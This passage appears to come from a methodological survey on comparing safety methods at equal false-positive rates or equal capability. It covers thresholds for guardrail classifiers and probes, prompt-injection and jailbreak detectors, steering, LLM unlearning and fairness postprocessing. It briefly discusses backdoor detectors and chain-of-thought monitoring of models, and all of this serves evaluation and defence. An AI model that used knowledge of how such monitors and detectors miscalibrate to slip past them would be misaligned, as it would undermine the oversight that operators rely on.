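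If a system's scores are log-likelihood ratios, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is log β, which is about 4.6 in this case. NIST fixes this threshold in advance and uses it to compute the actual cost. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. Suppose a system misses 20% of the target's recordings and wrongly accepts 0.3% of the others at the fixed threshold. Its actual cost is 0.20 + 99 × 0.003, or 0.497. If a higher threshold would have given rates of 25% and 0.1%, the minimum cost is at most 0.349. Most of the gap comes from a badly placed threshold, although NIST also pools the trials a little differently for the two figures.

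NIST ranks systems by a version of the actual cost, averaged over two values of π, and reports the minimum beside it. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the top audio systems had well-placed thresholds, even though some trials compared recordings in different languages. Systems that combined audio and video had lower costs but large calibration errors, mainly because of their visual components. The minimum cost alone would not have shown those errors. It can be reasonable to ignore calibration in a research competition, and *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) describes one that used minimum cost because it is insensitive to calibration. But someone choosing a system to deploy needs the actual cost as well.

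### Thresholds on new data

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested how safety classifiers behave when moved to a new benchmark. They asked seven vision-language models whether an input was safe or unsafe, and used the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. This probability depended on how the question was worded, so they compared several ways of handling the wording. One averaged the scores from 15 wordings, and another used the single wording that caught the most unsafe training examples within the false-positive target.

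Weng and colleagues set thresholds on the training data of one benchmark, UnsafeBench, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. With these thresholds, the average false-positive rates were between 5% and 6% on UnsafeBench's test data, but between 16.2% and 19.5% on a different benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. Because the rates also differed from one another, they added a retrospective comparison at equal false-positive rates.

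| Test | Safe inputs flagged, average of 15 (%) | Unsafe inputs caught, average of 15 (%) | Safe inputs flagged, single wording (%) | Unsafe inputs caught, single wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, frozen threshold | 6.0 | 29.7 | 5.9 | 30.7 |
| HoliSafe-Bench, frozen threshold | 17.4 | 40.7 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| HoliSafe-Bench, matched at 1% | 1 | 8.8 | 1 | 9.7 |
| HoliSafe-Bench, matched at 5% | 5 | 21.2 | 5 | 19.8 |
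| HoliSafe-Bench, matched at 10% | 10 | 30.5 | 10 | 28.1 |

With frozen thresholds on HoliSafe-Bench, averaging caught about 5 percentage points more of the unsafe inputs than the single wording but also raised more false alarms, so neither was better on both measures. At equal false-positive rates, averaging caught more unsafe inputs at 5% and 10% but fewer at 1%, so the curves cross.

The difference is much bigger for some individual models. With MiniCPM-V, averaging caught 54.4% of the unsafe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench and the single wording caught only 7.9%. But averaging also flagged 25.0% of the safe inputs, against 1.4% for the single wording. When the thresholds are set so that both flag 5% of the safe inputs, the single wording catches slightly more of the unsafe ones (20.9% against 19.8%), so averaging's 46-point lead came from the original thresholds.

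Calibration can also mean adjusting scores so that they work as probabilities. Weng and colleagues tried this, and the average false-positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench were still 17.4% for averaging and 19.5% for a single wording. For the averaged scores, this is because the adjustment was a strictly increasing function, which keeps the items in the same order. If the threshold goes through the same function, the detector flags exactly the same items as before. Weng and colleagues checked 127,428 decisions and found no changes.

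Thresholds for other kinds of detector also transfer poorly to new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that looks for suspicious similarity between texts. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 legitimate calibration replies from either of two models. On new tasks, it flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for hidden backdoors in language models could still separate triggered from normal inputs when the type of task changed, but it needed a different threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on different harmless data. It warns that jailbreak detectors calibrated on curated prompts may behave very differently on real chatbot traffic. Operators should therefore calibrate on a sample of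 their own traffic whenever they can.

### Thresholds after a model update

Updating a model can change a probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, even if the prompts stay the same, because the update changes the internal activity that the probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset, and fell by more than half in one.

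The share of harmless prompts flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. An update can do this by raising every score by a similar amount. The order of the prompts stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but harmless prompts that were just below the threshold end up above it. Changes in the spread of the scores matter too. In the second phase of the study, a statistical model that allowed for changes in both the mean and the spread of harmless scores matched the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a model that allowed only the mean to change.

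This Mistral update also seemed to improve detection, because the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. But when Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 35.1% of harmful ones, slightly fewer than before the update. After a different Mistral update, detection instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5% as the probe flagged far fewer harmful and harmless prompts, and AUROC again barely changed.

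Resetting the threshold takes little work if the operator keeps the harmless calibration prompts. The operator runs them through the updated model and chooses a new threshold from the new scores. In the nine combinations for which Shire and Kim report this repair, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The stored prompts can also warn the operator that the false-positive rate has changed. Across many layers of the models in the first phase, a check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the rate from the stored prompts' scores caught 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others.

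### Matching a rival's published rate

Researchers often can't run a competing detector, but they can adjust their own to the false-positive rate that the competitor reported. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) does this for Gate, a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads). The report appears to be the developer's own evaluation, since it is written for customers and describes the product's deployment.

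Gate's overall results show that F1 depends on the threshold. The same detector had an F1 of 97.4% at a threshold with a 1.0% false-positive rate, and 98.7% at one with a 4.2% rate. Which threshold has the higher F1 also depends on the share of attacks among the test items, which was about 73%. If the share had been 1%, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 65% at the first threshold and 32% at the second.

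For the matched comparisons, Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's published false-positive rate. This removes most of F1's ambiguity, because on one test set with a fixed false-positive rate, F1 can rise only if the detector catches more attacks. On the ILION-Bench benchmark, Gate's F1 at its usual threshold was 74.6%, against 85.2% for ILION, a competitor. At ILION's false-positive rate of 7.9%, Gate's F1 was 83.6%, so most of the gap came from the thresholds.

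Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose these thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, which they call "double-dipping", and that this slightly overstates Gate's results. Their confidence intervals reflect some of the uncertainty. A more serious problem is that they leave out some matched results. According to the notes to their main table, they do this for competitors other than Lakera Guard when matching would lower Gate's score.

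The comparison with Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, covers seven datasets, but the false-positive rates match on only two. Gate leads on those by 6.4 and 3.0 percentage points. On two others, the false-positive rate determines the score, so detectors with matched rates would score the same. For the remaining three, Goehausen and Sousa had no false-positive rate for Lakera and set Gate's to 1%. Gate's largest lead, 30.2 points, is on one of these three. Lakera's rate may have been much lower or higher than 1%, so that lead could reflect a better detector, a different threshold or both.

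### Products that return only a verdict

Some commercial guardrails return only a verdict, flagged or not flagged, without a score. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in *POLY-GUARD*. Several, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, provided no explicit scores, so the paper compared all 19 by their verdicts, reporting F1, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. On messaging content, Azure caught 12.7% of the unsafe examples and WildGuard, a model from the research institute AllenAI, caught 85.1%. These detection rates don't show whether Azure is much worse at recognising unsafe messages or has a much higher threshold.

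Kang and colleagues also chose not to use scores from the guardrails that could supply them, partly because those scores might not be accurate probabilities. But a ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so you can set a detector's threshold to any false-positive rate its scores allow, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

A product that returns only verdicts has one operating point, which researchers can compare with another detector's curve. They measure the product's false-positive rate on the calibration data and set the other detector's threshold to give the same rate. They then keep that threshold fixed and run both detectors on the test data. If both flag 3% of harmless test messages, but the product catches 70% of harmful ones and the other detector catches 78%, the other detector's point dominates. If the other detector's false-positive rate on the test data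 is 4% instead, the researchers should report both false-positive rates and can add a comparison matched on the test data as a diagnostic.

This comparison covers only one part of the curve. The product might do better than its rival at 1%, but customers can't find out unless the vendor lets them change the threshold or provides scores. Two products that give only verdicts are even harder to compare, because customers can't adjust either one to match the other's false-positive rate.

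## Comparing steering and unlearning methods at equal capability

Steering and unlearning methods change the model itself, so researchers can only find the guardrail value at a given setting by applying the method, having the changed model answer test questions and grading the answers. To compare methods at equal capability, they have to search for the setting at which each method reaches the value they want. Matching two detectors is easier, because researchers only need to pick a threshold for each from a list of scores.

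### Searching for a steering coefficient

Most steering methods use a simple formula. If A is the vector of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one layer while it processes a token, the steered activity is

A′ = A + αz,

where z is a direction for some trait, such as sycophancy, and α is the coefficient. A common way to find z is to average the activity over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. Raising α usually strengthens the trait, but the model's answers eventually become incoherent.

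In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering methods at equal coherence. They steered three language models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, all test cases from earlier research. One AI judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and another scored its coherence from 0 to 100. Trait strength takes the place of the safety metric here, and coherence is the guardrail metric.

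A binary search finds the coefficient that gives a coherence of 80. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the average coherence at 5 is above 80, the model can take stronger steering, so the search keeps the upper half of the range. Otherwise it keeps the lower half. It repeats this for a set number of steps or until the range is narrower than 0.01. Interpolating between the two tested coefficients with coherence just above and just below 80 then gives the trait score at 80. Suppose a coefficient of 1.56 gives a coherence of 83 and a trait score of 60, while 1.88 gives a coherence of 76 and a trait score of 74. A coherence of 80 is three-sevenths of the way from 83 to 76, so the trait score at 80 is 60 + (3/7) × 14, or 66.

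Matching steering methods takes much more work than matching detectors. Narrowing the range of coefficients from a width of 10 to below 0.01 takes ten halvings, and each test uses 200 answers (ten for each of 20 questions), so a full search needs about 2,000 answers for each trait and model. The search also assumes that coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. If coherence drops below 80, recovers and drops again, the search will find only one of the crossings and may miss a coefficient with a higher trait score.

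Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, PSR, varies the strength of steering from token to token. They had found that an instruction in the prompt changes the model's activity strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and they trained PSR to imitate this. They compared it with constant steering, which uses the same coefficient throughout, and with simply prompting the model to show the trait. They measured trait strength at a coherence of 80 and again at the average coherence of the prompted answers, which must have been above 80, since every steering method had a lower trait score there. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

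| Method | Trait strength at coherence 80 | Trait strength at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering, one layer | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| PSR, one layer, trained to match prompted answers | 96.8 | 45.0 |
| PSR, one layer, trained to match prompted activity | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| Constant steering, all layers | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| PSR, all layers, trained to match prompted activity | 99.2 | 96.4 |
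| Prompting | not measured | 95.7 |

At a coherence of 80, four of the five steering methods score within 2.4 points of one another because they are all close to the maximum. At the higher coherence, the same four range from 45.0 to 96.4, and their order changes. The version of PSR that imitates prompted answers scores higher than single-layer constant steering at a coherence of 80 but lower at the higher level. The same reversal occurs on Llama-3.2-3B, where PSR scores 89.6 against 79.3 for constant steering at a coherence of 80, and 52.6 against 57.4 at the higher level.

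The table also shows how easily an unmatched comparison can appear beside matched ones. At prompting's level of coherence, single-layer PSR has a trait score of 74.7 on this model, 21 points below prompting's 95.7. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that it scores higher than prompting, at 98.8, when its coherence is 80, but the prompted answers were more coherent than that. Their claim for all-layer PSR is sounder, because that version beats prompting on all three models at prompting's level of coherence.

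Equal coherence does not guarantee equal capability. The coherence judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100, so two methods could both score 80 while one gets far more facts wrong. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses accuracy on ordinary tasks as the guardrail metric. It compares methods' accuracy at equal steering success, instead of matching them on the guardrail metric.

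### Choosing the quality floor

Another approach is to set a minimum quality and report each method's strongest effect above it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) used this rule to test a steering method called CCS. An ordinary steering direction can pick up incidental features of the examples, such as their topic or style. CCS tries to remove these by keeping only the parts of the direction along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. The paper tested CCS and the other additive methods at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On two of its benchmarks, it reported the largest effect among the strengths at which both fluency and adherence to the prompt scored above 85 out of 100. This is the staircase function S(t) with two guardrail metrics instead of one.

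They acknowledge that the floor of 85 is arbitrary, and they repeated the selection with floors from 50 to 90. The Emotion benchmark tests whether steering can make a model's writing express emotions such as anger, and BIG5 does the same for five personality traits. The table gives the increase in the target emotion or trait over the unsteered model, averaged over three models. CAA uses the usual difference between averages as its steering direction, PCA and RepE find the direction in other ways, and Linear-AcT shifts and rescales the activity at several layers.

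| Benchmark | Method | Floor 50 (%) | Floor 75 (%) | Floor 85 (%) | Floor 90 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | CCS | 349 | 340 | 321 | 276 |
| Emotion | PCA | 321 | 292 | 249 | 201 |
| Emotion | CAA | 291 | 274 | 236 | 180 |
| Emotion | Linear-AcT | 161 | 161 | 161 | 158 |
| BIG5 | CCS | 37 | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| BIG5 | Linear-AcT | 26 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| BIG5 | CAA | 24 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| BIG5 | RepE | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

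On Emotion, raising the floor from 75 to 90 lowers CAA's score by 94 points, CCS's by 64 and that of Linear-AcT, whose gentler steering rarely damages the text, by only 3. CAA's lead over Linear-AcT shrinks from 130 points at a floor of 50 to 22 at a floor of 90. CCS ranks first throughout, so its win on Emotion does not depend on the choice of 85 as the floor.

On BIG5, CCS leads at every floor up to 85, but at 90 Linear-AcT is ahead by 25% to 17%. The two averages at 90 are not directly comparable, because Linear-AcT has no acceptable strength for one of the five traits on Gemma. Its average for that model therefore covers only four traits, while CCS's covers all five. RepE's average has the same problem. It rises from 11% to 14% under a stricter floor, even though a stricter floor only removes settings and so cannot improve the best result for any trait. The average rises because it no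 longer includes a trait that RepE handled badly.

The remedy is to average only over the targets for which every method qualifies. Xenos and colleagues did this on AxBench, a benchmark of 50 concepts with quality ratings from 0 to 2. Without a quality floor, CCS increased the benchmark's overall score by 404% and Linear-AcT by 198%. With a floor of 1.2, all 50 concepts qualify, and the increases are 303% and 162%. With a floor of 1.6, only 11 concepts qualify, and the increases are 91% for CCS and 87% for PCA. No concept qualifies at 1.7. Xenos and colleagues cite this loss of coverage as a reason for using no floor in their main AxBench results. That is a good reason to avoid a floor of 1.6, but a floor of 1.0 or 1.2 would have kept every concept.

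A floor can also treat methods unequally when the tested settings are far apart. If one method's fluency is 92 at a strength of 0.4 and 84 at 0.5, a floor of 85 limits it to 0.4, so it gives up effect that a method with a tested setting at 86 would keep. Testing more strengths near the floor reduces the problem, as does Heyman and Vandeputte's interpolation. No search procedure can determine the right floor, so researchers should report results at several floors, including the one the intended use requires.

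### Unlearning with control

Changing the setting of an unlearning method usually means training the model again, so a ten-round search could require ten training runs. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by adjusting each model after unlearning, a procedure they call "unlearning with control".

Their metric is extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can reproduce a known answer. Let |y| be the length of the answer in tokens, and let k be the smallest number of its opening tokens that the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly. Then

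ES = 1 − k / |y|.

A model that needs the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer to produce the rest has an extraction strength of 0.7. After unlearning, average extraction strength should be low on the targeted data and high on everything else. Wang and colleagues chose this metric from five candidates by attacking unlearned models in four ways, including jailbreak prompts and retraining on the targeted data. They looked for a close correlation between scores before and after an attack, and extraction strength did best overall.

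The adjustment is the weight mixing introduced earlier, (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁, where w₀ now stands for the weights before unlearning and w₁ for the weights after it. Let R(α) be the mixed model's average extraction strength on the data to keep, which Wang and colleagues call retention. They choose the largest α for which

R(α) > τ · R(0),

where τ is the fraction of the original retention that must survive. They set τ to 0.95 for a small model, Phi-1.5, and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Because retention falls fairly steadily as α rises, they can find α by the same halving procedure that Heyman and Vandeputte use for steering. Each step requires a new evaluation but no training. The methods are then ranked by extraction strength on the targeted data, where lower is better.

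Wang and colleagues tested methods for unlearning 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's data about invented authors. Gradient ascent, the simplest method they tested, reverses ordinary training so that the targeted answers become less likely. Adding a KL penalty discourages changes to the model's other answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an adaptation of DPO that pushes less hard as the targeted answers become unlikely, and they ran it with the same KL penalty. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the targeted data. The table gives extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B when 5% of the data is targeted. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.83 on the data to keep and 0.77 on the targeted data.

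| Method | Kept data, before mixing | Targeted data, before mixing | Kept data, after mixing | Targeted data, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent removes the most targeted data and NPO preserves the most of the data meant to be kept, so neither dominates. Gradient ascent has destroyed the model's memory of both, and when mixing restores most of the kept data, it also restores nearly all of the targeted data. With NPO, mixing raises extraction strength on the targeted data only from 0.09 to 0.11.

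Wang and colleagues conclude from a comparison like this that NPO is better overall. Across two models and three amounts of data to forget, however, each method has the lower score on the targeted data in three of the six cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent's good results come from overfitting to the exact wording. Their results on paraphrased versions of the data support this, since NPO leads there in five of the six cases.

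### Older methods after tuning

The KL penalty makes a bigger difference than the choice between gradient ascent and NPO. With the penalty, gradient ascent matches NPO's retention in the 5% test (0.7207 for both) and keeps slightly less of the targeted data (0.0953 against 0.1104). Much of NPO's advantage over plain gradient ascent may therefore come from the KL penalty, which gradient ascent can also use.

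The results for 1% and 10% on Llama-2-7B also favour the older methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on data the model should retain, and PO trains the model to answer "I don't know".

| Method | Kept data, 1% test | Targeted data, 1% test | Kept data, 10% test | Targeted data, 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
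| Gradient ascent | 0.754 | 0.133 | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| Gradient difference | 0.747 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.734 | 0.052 | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| PO | 0.751 | 0.239 | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| NPO | 0.738 | 0.254 | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.756 | 0.509 | 0.787 | 0.753 |

Gradient difference has the lowest score on the targeted data in both tests, and its retention is at least as high as NPO's. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers often dismissed gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective, and they attribute the better results to tuning the loss weight. In the 5% test, raising the weight on the KL penalty from 1 to 10 lowered gradient ascent's score from 0.69 to 0.10. NPO's score also fell, from 0.61 at a weight of 1 to 0.11 at a weight of 20. Comparing tuned NPO with untuned gradient ascent would have exaggerated NPO's lead.

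The older methods do less well on Phi-1.5, where NPO beats both gradient difference and the KL version in the 1% and 10% tests and practically ties with the KL version in the 5% test. Small gaps mean little, since NPO appears twice with the same settings in the tuning results for Llama-2-7B, and its 5% scores on the targeted data are 0.50 and 0.61.

### Why Wang and colleagues mix weights instead of retuning

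Researchers could match retention without mixing by adjusting each method's own settings until it keeps 90% of the original. Wang and colleagues decided against this partly because each new setting needs another round of unlearning, which they consider too much computation. They also found that mixing works the same way for all the methods and changes the model smoothly. The settings differ from method to method, and small changes in them can have large effects, so even intensive tuning often failed to reach the retention they wanted.

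Their tuning results support the point about sensitivity. In the 5% test on Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent with a KL weight of 7 scored 0.54 on the targeted data after mixing, and raising the weight to 10 reduced the score to 0.10. Mixing can restore lost retention, but the amount of targeted knowledge that comes back still depends on the settings of the original unlearning run.

The length of the run matters just as much. Wang and colleagues normally ran five passes through the data, but they also tried fewer with the KL version. After one pass, the mixed model's retention was 0.742 and its score on the targeted data was 0.581. After three, they were 0.750 and 0.005. Five passes gave 0.721 and 0.095, which is worse than three on both measures. Mixing moves a model along a straight line between its old and new weights, and if a run continues for too long, the models on that line may offer a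 worse trade-off between the two measures. This could particularly disadvantage plain gradient ascent, since its runs continued well after the model had lost the targeted data. Stopping it earlier might have produced a better mixed model.

### How equal the calibrated models are

The calibrated models do not all have equal retention. In the 10% test, retention ranges from 0.702 for gradient ascent to 0.787 for RMU. With τ at 0.90, the retention floor for Llama-2-7B models is 0.745, but seven of the 18 fall below it. Six of the 18 Phi-1.5 models also fall below their floor. This may be partly because the published search algorithm outputs the last α it tried, even if that α failed the test. Keeping the last α that passed would fix this.

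Unequal retention matters most when scores on the targeted data are close. In the 10% test, gradient difference dominates NPO because it keeps slightly more of everything else and much less of the targeted data. The comparison between PO and RMU is less certain. PO scores slightly lower on the targeted data (0.740 against 0.753), but it also keeps less of everything else, so matching their retention more closely could reverse their order.

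The choice of τ also affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% test with different floors and report that the order of the methods did not change. On Llama-2-7B, however, it did:

| Floor (τ) | Gradient ascent, kept data | Gradient ascent, targeted data | NPO, kept data | NPO, targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
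| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent ranks third of the six methods at the two lower floors and last at 0.9. NPO ranks fourth at the lower floors and second at 0.9. A developer who could accept losing half of the model's other knowledge might therefore prefer gradient ascent to NPO, but one who needs to keep 90% of it would do better with NPO.

Even at the lower floors, the two methods are not matched. Mixing can only move a model back towards its original weights, so it can only weaken unlearning. Before any mixing, NPO's model keeps about 60% of the original retention, which is already more than a floor of 0.4 requires. At that floor, the other five methods have retention between 0.30 and 0.35, while NPO stays at 0.54. To compare all six at 0.35, researchers would have to rerun NPO with a stricter setting.

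The ranking also applies to mixed models, which the inventors of these methods did not propose to deploy. Wang and colleagues suggest that mixing could be useful in practice, since it preserves a model's overall performance even after plain gradient ascent. The calibrated ranking is relevant to a developer who plans to mix weights, but one who plans to use an unlearning method by itself needs results for the unmixed model at a setting that keeps enough of its abilities.

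Retention is also a narrow measure of those abilities, because it covers only how well the model recites answers about the other invented authors. Two models with equal retention could still differ in arithmetic or programming, so a developer should check those skills separately before treating the models as equally capable.

### Equal capability at a higher compute cost

When two models are matched on capability, the safer one can also be worse in a way that the comparison leaves out, such as using more compute. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers can usually set how much a model reasons. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a smaller model set to reason more could match the capability of a larger model set to reason little, and that the smaller model's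 reasoning was easier to monitor. But the smaller model used more compute in total.

Suppose the smaller model needs a quarter as much compute per token but writes eight times as many tokens. It uses twice as much compute per answer. At equal capability it is the safer choice, but the operator needs the extra compute for every request. The compute penalty for SGTM, by contrast, expresses lost knowledge as training compute, which a developer uses once. An operator with a fixed budget should also compare the models at equal compute. The larger model could then reason for longer, which might make it both more capable and easier to monitor than it was at low effort.

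## When methods start from different models: a large test on fairness methods

Comparing two methods at the same value of the guardrail metric can still mislead if the methods start from different models. A poor method applied to a strong model can beat a good method applied to a weak one. The best evidence of this comes from algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) retested a range of fairness methods and found that one of the simplest did at least as well as all the others.

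### Error rates and group thresholds

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by how likely they are to repay, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. The lender might approve 80% of the white applicants who would repay, but only 65% of the Black applicants who would. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalised odds. It requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every group (the true-positive rate), and the same share of applicants who would default (the false-positive rate). The largest difference between groups in either rate, or "the gap", takes the place of the safety metric (lower is better), and accuracy is the guardrail metric.

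Hardt and colleagues also showed how to meet this standard without retraining the model. Their method, postprocessing, gives each group its own threshold. With a lower threshold for Black applicants, the lender would approve more who would repay, but also more who would default. The lender therefore usually has to adjust both groups' thresholds and may have to decide some cases at random.

According to Cruz and Hardt, hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on postprocessing. Some proposed preprocessing methods, which alter the training data. Others proposed in-processing methods, which build the fairness requirement into training.

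### Unequal gaps and unequal base models

Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in these comparisons. The first is to compare methods that leave different gaps between groups. Most preprocessing and in-processing methods leave some gap, while researchers usually applied postprocessing to remove the gap completely. They did so mainly because a simple algorithm existed for exact equality and popular software had none for approximate equality.

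Exact equality can reduce accuracy a lot. Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 10%, the model can reach a true-positive rate of 80% in one group but only 70% in the other. To equalise the groups at that false-positive rate, the lender has to lower the first group's true-positive rate to 70%, which makes decisions about that group less accurate. If a difference of 10 percentage points is acceptable, the lender can keep both rates as they are.

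Cruz and Hardt therefore define an r-relaxed constraint. For every pair of groups a and b, and for both outcomes y (repaying or defaulting), it requires

| P(approved | a, y) − P(approved | b, y) | ≤ r.

Setting the relaxation r to 0 gives exact equality. For any r, researchers find the most accurate group thresholds by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can usually solve in seconds here. They can therefore vary r to trace postprocessing's whole trade-off curve from one trained model.

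The second error is to compare methods built on different base models. An in-processing method may look better than postprocessing only because its scores predict repayment better. To check this, Cruz and Hardt take the model that the fairness method produced and choose the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how accurate the model's scores could be without the fairness constraint.

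Unprocessing works because a fairness constraint can change a model's decisions without destroying the information in its scores. For instance, training under the constraint might raise all the scores in one group, and a higher threshold for that group would reverse the effect. But new thresholds cannot change the order of applicants within a group, so if training has damaged that order, unprocessing will not restore the model that ordinary training would have produced.

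Cruz and Hardt illustrate the procedure with two of the models they trained. The most accurate is called Plain here, and the one with the best average of accuracy and fairness is called Fair. The following figures are invented.

| Model and thresholds | Accuracy (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, original | 82 | 20 |
| Plain, postprocessed with r = 0 | 77 | 0 |
| Plain, postprocessed with r = 0.05 | 80 | 5 |
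| Fair, original | 79 | 5 |
| Fair, unprocessed | 81 | 18 |

Neither original model is better on both accuracy and gap. This is still true after postprocessing Plain to exact equality, since Fair is then 2 points more accurate but has a larger gap. When both models have a gap of 5 points, Plain is 1 point more accurate. Plain does better because Fair's scores allow an accuracy of only 81% even without a constraint, as unprocessing shows.

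Now suppose a paper had compared Fair with a weaker ordinary model that is 78% accurate without any constraint and 76% accurate at a gap of 5 points. Fair would win by 3 points at the same gap. But unprocessing would show that Fair's scores also had a 3-point lead without any constraint. If group thresholds on Fair's scores again gave 79% accuracy at a gap of 5 points, Fair's whole advantage would have come from its scores rather than from the way it enforced fairness.

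Cruz and Hardt found the same pattern as in the table when they used real census data on income. The two models were incomparable at first. After unprocessing, Plain was more accurate, and its postprocessing curve was better than Fair's.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They used four ordinary algorithms: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They tested each algorithm alone and with each of two preprocessing methods, which makes 12 combinations. The other eight used three in-processing methods, not all of which work with every algorithm.

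For each combination they trained 50 models with randomly chosen training settings, which made 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total. Five scenarios used US census data to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment, with people divided into four racial groups. Another five repeated these tasks with only the two largest groups. The eleventh used a smaller survey of medical care.

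In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and selected the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then postprocessed that model at values of r spaced 0.01 apart and compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. They estimated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test data and recalculating the results (bootstrapping).

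In all 11 scenarios, the curve from the one selected model dominated or matched every other model, within the confidence intervals. This comparison favored the other methods, because each could contribute the best of its 50 models at any gap. Moritz Hardt helped invent postprocessing and so had a stake in the result, but he and Cruz published their code and the results for every model.

Some scenarios provide stronger evidence than others. With two racial groups, the selected models for moving house and employment already had gaps below 1 percentage point, so there was little to fix. The medical survey had wide confidence intervals, which could hide a real advantage for another method. The five census tasks with four groups are a more demanding test. On income, for instance, the selected model's gap before postprocessing was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

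Fairness methods may still be useful. On three of the study's five main tasks, the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy had used one. These methods may have helped by producing better scores, even if group thresholds could then handle the fairness requirement. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may partly explain why some fairness methods were more accurate than ordinary gradient boosting. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train.

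### When postprocessing fails

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that postprocessing is close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting probably produces scores that are close enough on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Postprocessing can do much worse if the model has discarded information that a fair decision needs.

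*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of all applicants repay. Group membership predicts repayment with 90% accuracy, and a second feature, such as past payments, predicts it with 80% accuracy. A model that returns only "yes" or "no" and minimises its errors uses only group membership, because that is the better predictor whenever the two disagree. It approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Postprocessing cannot tell people within a group apart, so it can equalise the error rates only by ignoring the prediction, which reduces accuracy to 50%. A model trained with the fairness constraint would have used past payments and reached 80%.

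The result is different if the model returns accurate probabilities. With the two features making independent errors, the estimated chances of repaying are:

| Past payments | Group more likely to repay (%) | Group less likely to repay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 97 | 31 |
| Bad | 69 | 3 |

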